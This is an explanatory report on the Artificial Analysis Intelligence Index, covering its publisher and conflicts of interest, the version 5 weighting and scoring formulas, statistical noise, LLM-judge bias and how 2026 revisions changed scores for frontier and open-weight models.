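# The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: how it compares frontier and open-weight AI models, and what it misses

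## What the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is and who publishes it

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a score from 0 to 100 for AI language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company headquartered in San Francisco, gives every model the same tests and takes a weighted average of the results. It replaces some of the tests from time to time and gives each revision a version number. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A score means little without its version number because the tests differ in difficulty. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 64.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when the model launched in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65, but on harder tests.

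That 65 puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November 2026, and its five-point gain over its predecessor puts it at about 62. Artificial Analysis' announcement, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 still leads, but the places just below it may have changed.

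All of these are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable available at a given date. Models can lose that status quickly. GPT-5.2, for example, led in January 2026, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. These models are also proprietary, so customers can use them through the developer's products or a licensed host but cannot get a copy of the model itself. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run them on their own machines. Artificial Analysis avoids calling these models "open source" because many have licences too restrictive to qualify.

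Developers and corporate buyers watch the rankings closely, as VentureBeat noted in January, and so do the companies whose models appear in them. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" on X after a new Meta model passed every Google model on the index in September. George Cameron, one of the two founders of Artificial Analysis, claimed in a June talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), that the company's website had millions of users. He added that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had cited its results at product launches in the preceding weeks.

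Researchers use the score more cautiously. Raschka (2026) explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that he lists it beside the technical details in his gallery of model designs as a broad check on new releases, though it cannot show which design choice made a model better. On 2 November, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5.0 total. He also notes that some totals on Artificial Analysis's model pages are estimates, used until an independent evaluation is done.

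### From a test question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and its score is the share of right answers. The Intelligence Index is a composite index, which combines the results of nine benchmarks, including HLE-Diamond, into one number. Like any average, that number hides differences between the individual results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of the models measured, but other models led on six of the nine benchmarks.

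On HLE-Diamond, a model only has to give an answer, whereas an agentic task requires it to produce a piece of work over many steps, acting, checking the result and choosing its next move. In AA-Briefcase, the company's own benchmark of office work, the model gets the files of a simulated business project (Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, board papers) and has up to 500 turns to produce the required documents. A language model only generates text, so to open a spreadsheet it needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and turn limits during a test. The company's harness, Stirrup, runs the model's commands on an isolated machine with no internet access and collects the finished files.

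A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. The rankings therefore print "(max)" or "(high)" after a model's name, and somebody who runs a model at low effort shouldn't expect the performance shown at the top of the chart.

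Most of the tests with a clear right answer use a measure called pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed when each attempt counts as a first try. In the notation of the methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes, each attempt *i* has a value *p* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and *k* is the number of attempts:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that models carry out on a computer's command line. Each model tries each task three times, and its score is the percentage of the 198 attempts that succeed. A model that solves half the tasks every time and one that succeeds about half the time on every task can both score 50%, though the difference matters to someone who needs a dependable tool.

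A market analysis or a slide deck has no single right answer, so in part of AA-Briefcase a judge compares two models' work on the same task and prefers one or calls a tie. The company uses many such comparisons to fit Elo ratings, a method from chess in which a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It anchors the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss.

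An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, decides these contests. Such a judge may favour work that resembles its own, so Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and picks one of them for each verdict. This should even out the bias among those three companies, but it does less for developers with no model on the panel.

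Changes in grading alone can move scores. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several older grading models with a newer one, chosen because it agreed closely with human judgement. Most models' scores moved by less than a point after that month's revision, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model, which is more than the current gap between second and third place.

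Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.68%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. That gap is too small to help a buyer choose between them. Artificial Analysis dropped AIME 2025 in January. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

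High scores may also come from contamination. If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may simply have learned them. To prevent this, testers can use a private test set, whose tasks or answers they keep unpublished so that nobody can train a model on them, as with the 132 coding tasks of FrontierCode 2.0. Version 5 of the index is the first in which tests with private tasks or unpublished answers make up a majority, at 60%.

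### The company behind the index

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. The fullest account of its history is an interview with both founders, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant who is now chief executive, was building an AI research assistant for lawyers. He kept having to work out which model was good enough for each step, and how fast and expensive it was. Hardly anyone was measuring this independently, so he and his co-founder, Cameron, built a website that did. They launched it in January 2024 and paid for the tests themselves, which cost a few hundred dollars. Two years later the company had just over 20 staff. It now says it covers more than 500 models and over 100 companies that host them.

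The founders decided early on to run every test themselves because developers' own figures were not comparable. For example, Hill-Smith told Latent Space that Google gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every topic of a popular knowledge test so that it could report a better result than GPT-4. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and no worked examples.

The website is free. Artificial Analysis makes money by selling subscriptions to its reports on choosing and deploying AI, and by selling private benchmarking. Its benchmarking customers include AI developers, so it sells services to some of the companies whose models it evaluates publicly. Hill-Smith says "no one pays to be on the website", and Cameron says the public benchmarks have no commercial model around them.

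The investors in Artificial Analysis have interests of their own. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who run the start-up programme AI Grant, provided the seed funding, and Meta, whose models the index ranks, hired both of them in 2025. Artificial Analysis also names as backers Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board; Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models; Guillermo Rauch of the software company Vercel; and Andrew Ng. DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded, disclosed his stake when it covered the index in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, is also a backer, and much of what outsiders know about the company's internal rules comes from his Latent Space interview with its founders.

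Artificial Analysis also has working ties with AI companies. It helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5 before release, then announced on launch day that the model had taken first place. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, released FrontierCode 2.0, and Artificial Analysis added it to the index the same day. Artificial Analysis (2026) recruited Nvidia, whose models it ranks, along with IBM, Vercel and the start-up Collinear AI as partners for a separate index of cyber defence. Hill-Smith acknowledged in the interview that partnerships with leading companies require care over independence, but said he was comfortable with them given the right disclosure.

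The best-known safeguard is what the founders call their mystery shopper policy. A developer that wants a score ready for launch day may give Artificial Analysis private access to a model before release, but that model may not be the one customers later get. Artificial Analysis therefore registers accounts that don't use its own domain and reruns its intelligence and speed tests as an ordinary customer would. It tells developers that it does this. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that none has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat either.

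Mystery shopping is a good check on one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't address developers working towards the tests, which Hill-Smith considers a larger problem and doesn't regard as cheating. He said models became exceptional at competition mathematics, but only some of that skill carried over to the work people wanted from them. His answer is to keep building new tests. Mystery shopping also can't check the choice of tests and weights, where the company has the most discretion and where a bias, even an unintentional one, would be hardest to see.

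These ties are not evidence that anyone has bought or influenced a ranking, but they matter more than they used to. When the index consisted mostly of public benchmarks, a sceptic with some money could rerun them and compare the results. Private test sets make the score harder for developers to game, but also harder for outsiders to check. The company publishes its grading rules and many of its prompts, which helps, but readers now have to trust the company for a large part of the index.

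### What the company claims for the score

Artificial Analysis calls the index a helpful synthesis of a model's overall intelligence and says that, like all such measures, it may not apply directly to every use. But it also says it is confident that the index is more useful for comparing models than "any other metric in existence today". Hill-Smith makes a milder claim, calling it the best single number for how smart a model is and pointing to the website's charts for the details. The stronger claim is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of intelligence to compare the index with.

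Hill-Smith said in January that Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until it can place a model's score within about one point either way, at 95% confidence, and VentureBeat reported a similar figure for version 4. On that basis, Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to act on, while Fable 5.2's lead over both is real, at least on these nine tests. The margin covers random variation between runs of the same test, but a different and equally sensible set of tests could still rank the models differently.

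The index is also narrower than the word "intelligence" suggests. It mainly tests models on English text. Some tests include images for models that accept them, such as the page images in GDP.pdf, a benchmark of long professional documents. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately and leaves them out of the score. Its Multilingual Index covers 16 languages, from Chinese and Hindi to Yoruba and Burmese. A firm choosing a model to answer customers' phone calls in Portuguese would have to start from those separate results.

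## How version 5 turns nine tests into one score

Version 5 groups its nine tests into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total score. The tests within a category don't count equally, and they differ greatly in size and in what earns credit. The table lists the rules Artificial Analysis publishes for version 5.0.1.

| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Tasks or answers |
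|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating, rescaled | Private |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking a guardrail | Private |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | Share of attempts that meet every criterion | Public |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Weighted rubric score; zero for failing a blocking check | Private |
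| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Pass@1 | Public |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Pass@1 | Public |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Pass@1 | Private |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination (5%) | Private |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Pass@1 | Public |

This report has not yet described four of these tests. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out office routines across simulated copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of research tasks done on a command line, CritPt contains research-level physics problems, and AA-Omniscience contains factual questions on 42 topics.

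By early December 2026, the company's website labeled the index 5.0.2. It also listed Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated checking programs. Version 4.1 has presumably replaced 4.0 in the index, which would change some scores slightly but not how the index combines them.

That arithmetic is a weighted average. With every result on a scale from 0 to 100:

Index = 0.15 × AA-Briefcase + 0.05 × AutomationBench + 0.05 × GDP.pdf + 0.15 × FrontierCode + 0.10 × Terminal-Bench + 0.15 × Terminal-Bench-Science + 0.10 × CritPt + 0.10 × Omniscience accuracy + 0.05 × Omniscience non-hallucination + 0.10 × HLE-Diamond

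The nine tests give ten numbers because AA-Omniscience gives two. The weights add up to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 100.

### Putting unlike results on one scale

Most of the tests already produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis converts it:

AA-Briefcase score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, when version 5 launched. Subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000 gives 0.656, which at a 15% weight adds 9.8 index points. A model with a 100-point Elo lead would win about 64% of office-work comparisons on the usual Elo scale, but that lead adds only 0.75 points to its index score.

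The rating combines whether the work meets a list of specific requirements, how good its analysis is, and how professional it looks. LLM judges compare pairs of submissions for analysis and presentation. For the requirements, Artificial Analysis sets up artificial contests in which a fixed rule picks the winner from the two models' results, without a judge. It then fits ratings with a statistical model that allows for mistaken verdicts at a rate estimated from past judgements.

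A model would need a rating of 2500 to earn the full 15 points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort anchors the scale at 1000, so a model rated 2500 would be expected to win about 5,600 times for every loss against it. In practice, the index therefore has a ceiling somewhat below 100.

Ratings also shift a little whenever new models join the comparisons. To keep old totals from changing, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it enters the index. A model's rating on the public leaderboard can therefore differ from the one used in its total.

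AA-Omniscience poses a different problem, because a wrong answer to a factual question can do more harm than no answer. The index uses accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. The index doesn't use the benchmark's own headline score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores questions the model declines.

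A model that knows the answers to half of the 3,000 questions and declines the rest earns 5 points for accuracy and the full 5 for non-hallucination. If it instead guesses on the other half and gets a fifth of them right, its accuracy rises to 60%, which earns 6 points. But all the remaining questions now have wrong answers, so it loses the 5 points for non-hallucination, and its contribution to the index falls from 10 points to 6. Oddly, a model that declined every question would still earn 5 index points.

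GDP.pdf has the strictest marking. Its 100 tasks come with 1,275 criteria, nearly 13 each, and an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 26% of its attempts. Real failures tend to cluster, so that figure is only a guide, but it explains why Meta's Muse Wonder Full could lead the test in October with 33%. All-pass marking makes sense for a contract review in which one missed clause spoils the work, but the average share of criteria met is more useful to someone who will check the draft anyway. Artificial Analysis also calculates that average but leaves it out of the index.

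AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for a task, but an agent scores zero if it changes something it should have left alone. Suppose the task is to update ten customer records without editing the archived ones. An agent that updates six and changes nothing else scores 60%, while one that updates all ten but also edits an archived record scores zero. A program checks the final state of the simulated apps, so no LLM judge has to decide whether the damage mattered. FrontierCode has a similar rule, in which failing any blocking check reduces an attempt's score to zero.

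Artificial Analysis scores text-only models on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, including 272 with pictures that these models can't see. Those 272 questions are worth up to 2.7 index points. A buyer who will send the model only text might reasonably want to ignore those questions.

### From category scores to a total

The French company Mistral's Mistral Large 4 makes a convenient worked example because Raschka (2026) publishes its category scores. On 2 November it had 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Since each category counts for a quarter:

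(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

The official total was 26.0. The match won't always be this close, because Raschka uses the public Elo rating and Artificial Analysis uses the frozen one. He also warns readers not to reconstruct totals from his category scores. Within each category, he divides the weights by 25%, so FrontierCode makes up 60% of the coding score and Terminal-Bench 40%.

A model could also total 26 by scoring 26 in every category, or 52 in two categories and zero in the others. Statisticians who build composite measures call this compensation, meaning that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. In version 5, whatever a model's current scores, gaining one index point takes about 7 more percentage points on FrontierCode or Terminal-Bench-Science, 10 on HLE-Diamond, 20 on GDP.pdf, or 133 more Elo points on AA-Briefcase. A model whose FrontierCode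 score rose from 40% to 47% while its GDP.pdf score fell from 30% to 10% would therefore end up with about the same total.

That may be acceptable for a general ranking, but much less so for a firm that needs one model to do several jobs, because a model that is excellent at physics but unreliable with spreadsheets is no use for accounting.

Single tasks in the small tests also carry a lot of weight. Solving one CritPt problem on every attempt adds 0.25 index points, as much as solving 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Reliably solving five more Terminal-Bench-Science tasks would raise a model's score by just over a point.

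### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

If every model scored 97% on a test, the test could carry half the weight and still have no effect on the ranking. What matters is the weight multiplied by how widely the scores vary. More exactly, a test's share of the spread in total scores is:

share = weight × spread of the test's scores × correlation with the total / spread of the totals

"Spread" here means the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far values lie from their average. The correlation matters because a test on which generally weak models do well brings the models' total scores closer together.

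AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each carry 15% of the index, but they don't separate models equally. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each put three to four times as many index points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as AA-Briefcase does. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard lists the two models at 1796 and 1672 Elo, which works out to a difference of 0.9 index points. The difference is 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus 5.5 scored 59% and Kimi 34%. On FrontierCode it is 3.1 points, using the 25.5% for Kimi that 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

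The same leaderboard runs from 1811 in first place to 1653 in fifteenth, a gap worth 1.2 index points. The gap counts for so little because the conversion formula divides by 2000, a much wider range than the leading models occupy. Dividing by 1500 instead would make the differences among these fifteen count a third more. The starting point of 500 matters less, because changing it would move all the models by the same amount, as long as none of them hit the limits. Artificial Analysis says it may change these numbers as models improve, which would affect comparisons with earlier totals in the same way as a change in the test's weight.

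Selecting the questions can have the same effect. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of CritPt v2's 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% at maximum effort, 11 percentage points apart. If both models solved the 30 easier problems every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, only about 6 points apart. Dropping the easy problems is sensible, since they no longer separate the leading models, but it also makes CritPt's 10% weight count for nearly twice as much among those models.

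The categories also overlap. *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of tests, labels Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt v2 as tests of both science and coding. Together with the two tests in the coding category, they make up half the index. The labels are fair, since scientific work now involves a lot of programming, but a reader who sees "Coding (25%)" could easily underestimate how much programming skill raises a model's score.

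### When another formula would change the order

Giving each of the four categories a quarter of the score is a reasonable default when users have different needs, but it is a matter of judgement. From June to August 2026, version 4.1 gave 34% to the category now called knowledge work, 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general knowledge. Applying those weights to Mistral Large 4's current category scores would raise its total from 26.0 to 27.2.

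A change like that can reverse a ranking. As an example, we can compare Mistral Large 4 with a hypothetical model that scores 25 in every category, using three formulas. The first is the version 5 formula. The second suits an engineering team, with 30% each for coding and science and 20% each for the other two categories. The third is a geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four category scores.

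| Model | Equal quarters | More coding and science | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| Model with 25 in every category | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Mistral Large 4 wins under the official formula because of its knowledge work results, but loses under both alternatives. A geometric mean penalises uneven results because a low score lowers the whole product. The United Nations Development Programme adopted the geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income.

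A geometric mean would be awkward here, however. A zero in any category would make the total zero, and a few lucky successes in science could sharply raise a weak model's total. A geometric mean also needs scores with a meaningful zero. AA-Briefcase has only a starting point of 500, which Artificial Analysis picked, and a different starting point could change the order of the models. The plain average is cruder, but it is easier to understand and its flaws are easy to see. Publishing the category scores beside the total helps buyers more than a more sophisticated average would.

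Real models near the top also score closely enough for the weights to affect their order. At the launch of version 5, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. In the science category, the published results work out to 59.8 for Opus 5.5 and 66.6 for Astra, assuming that Astra's CritPt score at high effort also holds at maximum effort. To lead by one point overall, Opus 5.5 must have been about 3.6 points ahead on average in the other three categories. Raising the weight of science from 25% to 35%, and shrinking the others equally, would therefore have tied the two models. Because the published totals are whole numbers, the weight at which they tie could be anywhere from just above 25% to about 42%, and a research laboratory could easily defend a weight in that range.

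Changing the tests, like changing the weights, can alter the ranking even if the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.3 in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53. Under version 5 in October, Astra scored 57, while Fable 5.1 could have scored no more than 55, the third-place model's score.

One alternative to setting the weights by hand is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. Its results still depend on which tests people choose.

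### How much of a score is noise

A model's total depends partly on luck, because its score could change if it tried the same tasks again or was given a different set of equally suitable tasks. Repeated attempts reduce the luck in how it does on the same tasks, but only more tasks can reduce the luck in which tasks were chosen. The choice of tasks matters more to a buyer, whose own work won't be among the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench.

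The size of the second kind is easy to estimate roughly. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that could have been on the test, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. It is largest when *p* is one half. Leading models score close to that on the four smallest tests that remain after excluding AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and the question sets. Multiplying a test's standard error by the test's weight gives the error's effect on the index.

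| Test | Tasks | Standard error on the test | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 percentage points | 0.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the four effects combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 1.5 index points. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience barely add to this because they have so many questions.

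This figure is close to an upper limit for those four tests because it treats each task as a single success or failure, whereas models get three to five attempts and FrontierCode gives partial credit. If a model always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half, the error stays at 1.5 however many attempts it gets. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, repeated attempts reduce the error to about 0.8. For most models, the error is probably between these values.

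Comparisons between two models are somewhat safer than this suggests, because both models face the same tasks. If a test happens to contain unusually hard problems, both suffer. With a correlation *r* between the two models' results from task to task, and the same standard error for each, the error in the difference between them is:

error in the difference = standard error × √(2(1 − r))

If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as a single score. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to a little under 1 point. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in October could therefore easily have been due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2's current lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is about three points, or roughly two standard errors, so Fable would probably still lead on a new set of tasks.

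The problem is worse for individual tests. In the DoNews report, Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% on FrontierCode, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna 25.2%. With 132 tasks, the standard error at that level is nearly 4 percentage points, so these scores can't establish which of the three models is better.

Artificial Analysis publishes no margin of error for the version 5 total in its methodology. Hill-Smith's one-point margin for an earlier version covers only variation between repeated runs, so it doesn't conflict with the estimate here. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own composite measure, lists a lower and upper bound for each model's score, and Artificial Analysis could do the same.

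Artificial Analysis does publish intervals for AA-Briefcase, and they look narrow. Most of the leading models have a margin of about 10 Elo points in each direction, which is less than 0.1 index points. The margins are around 26 Elo points on GDPval-AA, an office-work test that version 5 dropped. But the narrow intervals probably reflect the number of comparisons more than the range of work. All 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase belong to just four simulated projects, and tasks from the same project share files and background, so a model that misunderstands one client's business may do badly on many of them. Using four different projects could change the ratings by much more than 10 points.

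### Judges from the companies in the ranking

LLM judges can add an error that more tasks or more attempts won't remove. An OpenAI model is the only LLM judge on FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together make up 45% of the index. A panel of models from three companies judges AA-Briefcase, which makes up another 15%. Programs check the results of the tests that make up the remaining 40%.

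Much of the 45% leaves the judge little room for favouritism. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, the judge compares an answer with a reference answer, and it is hard to favour one's own style when checking whether two numbers match. GDP.pdf and FrontierCode involve more interpretation, since the judge must decide whether a piece of work meets a written criterion. For GDP.pdf, the judge is given one criterion at a time and isn't told which model it is grading. It isn't given the source document either, so it depends on the criterion being right.

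The October results show no obvious favouritism towards OpenAI. No OpenAI model came first on any of the four tests with an OpenAI judge. Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full led GDP.pdf. GPT-6 Astra's two wins came on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, where an LLM judge could not have helped it. But a biased judge could still have narrowed Anthropic's lead without overturning it, which would not be visible from the rankings alone.

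AA-Briefcase depends more on the judges' taste, because "better analysis" and "more professional presentation" have no answer key. The panel for those comparisons is Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a separate set of older models checks the list of requirements. Each requirement goes to the same judge for every model, so that a strict judge is equally strict with all of them. The ranking is again hard to explain by simple self-preference. Anthropic's models take the first six places, but OpenAI has a judge on the panel and no model in the top 15, while Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot have no judge and hold four of those 15 places between them.

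This bias could change the total only slightly. If a company's judge favoured the company's own models by enough to give them an extra 100 Elo points when judging alone, they would gain 0.75 index points. Because that judge gives only a third of the verdicts, the gain would be nearer 0.25. The conversion formula that makes AA-Briefcase less influential than its weight suggests also limits the effect of biased judging.

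A subtler risk is that all the judges prefer qualities, such as greater length or neater formatting, that the people who use the work don't. A panel of three similar models can't correct for this, but comparing the judges with human experts can. Artificial Analysis chose its judge for HLE-Diamond by checking candidates against human judgement on two older tests. It also tested a panel of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for self-preference on a separate legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, and found minimal bias. That result is encouraging for the method, but it involved different judges and different work.

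The most informative check of the index would be to regrade the same FrontierCode and GDP.pdf attempts with another company's model and publish both sets of scores.

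## How two revisions in 2026 widened the measured gap to open-weight models

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on the index, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model, or model about to become one, had scored so highly against the frontier before. Four days later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced version 4.3.2 of the index with version 5, the same Kimi model had 46, Astra had 57 and Opus 5.5 still had 58.

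The timing was bad for Moonshot, but that was probably a coincidence. Artificial Analysis had announced in early September that it had been building version 5 for months. A revision in June had already affected an earlier Kimi model in much the same way.

### The versions since 2024

The index dates from January 2024. Versions 2.0 to 2.2, between February and August 2025, brought in a newer set of competition mathematics, a test of following instructions called IFBench, and AA-LCR, which asks questions about long documents. Version 2.1 lasted one day. The later changes, with reasons drawn from the changelog and announcements, were these:

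| Version | Introduced | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-support test | To measure agentic work |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt | Top models had largely mastered the old tests |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Upgraded three agentic tests and gave agentic work more weight; dropped IFBench | More realistic tasks; IFBench was saturated |
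| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Replaced older grading models | Closer agreement with human graders |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; dropped GPQA Diamond | Saturation; to make gaming harder |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0; added AutomationBench-AA | Harder coding, broader office work, more private tasks |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; revised three tests; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | Private tests in the majority; more room for progress |
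| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded CritPt v2 | More robust grading |

Version 4.0 caused the largest fall in the top score, from 73 to 50. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* lists GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48. Artificial Analysis lowered the scores deliberately to leave room for later models, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Comparing a December score with a January one would therefore wrongly suggest that AI had become much worse. Raschka avoids this mistake in his gallery by storing version 4.3.2 and version 5 scores in separate fields.

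New tests can also change the distance between two models, as the June revision did.

### June: the same models, twice the gap

In late April, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5, then the leading proprietary model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap had narrowed from about 13 points a year earlier. Version 4.1 of the index came out on 16 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published new scores for the same models.

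| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 52 | 44 | −8 | 8 → 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 | 6 → 12 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 | 6 → 13 |

The April and June results appear to cover the same model variants. GPT-5.5 ran at its extra-high effort setting both times, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at maximum. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo are labeled "reasoning" versions in the April results but have no setting listed in June. In July, though, Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed Kimi K2.6 at +6 on AA-Omniscience, the same score the reasoning version had in April.

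Kimi also went from leading DeepSeek by two points in April to trailing it by one in June, but both differences are too small to mean much.

Part of the change came from the new category weights, which raised agentic work from 25% of the index to 34%, mostly at the expense of the general category. If *a*, *c*, *s* and *g* are Kimi's deficits to GPT-5.5 in agentic work, coding, science and the general category under the old tests, the new weights alone would have changed the gap by:

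change = 0.09a − 0.01c − 0.01s − 0.07g

A six-point gap at equal weights means Kimi's deficits in the four categories added up to 24 points. If Kimi wasn't ahead in any category, the change is at most 0.09 × 24, or about 2.2 points, which would require the whole deficit to be in agentic work. The real figure was probably smaller, since Kimi was also well behind on science and coding tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the three open-weight models scored 34–36% and GPT-5.5 scored 44%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the open-weight models scored 43–46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

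So at least four of the six extra points came from changes to the tests. The upgraded tests let models work for longer. Terminal-Bench Hard stopped a model after 100 turns or a million input tokens, while its replacement allowed 250 turns and set no token limit. GDPval-AA, the office-work test, also went from 100 turns to 250, and a panel of three judges took over its grading. Longer limits mainly help models that are still making progress after 100 turns.

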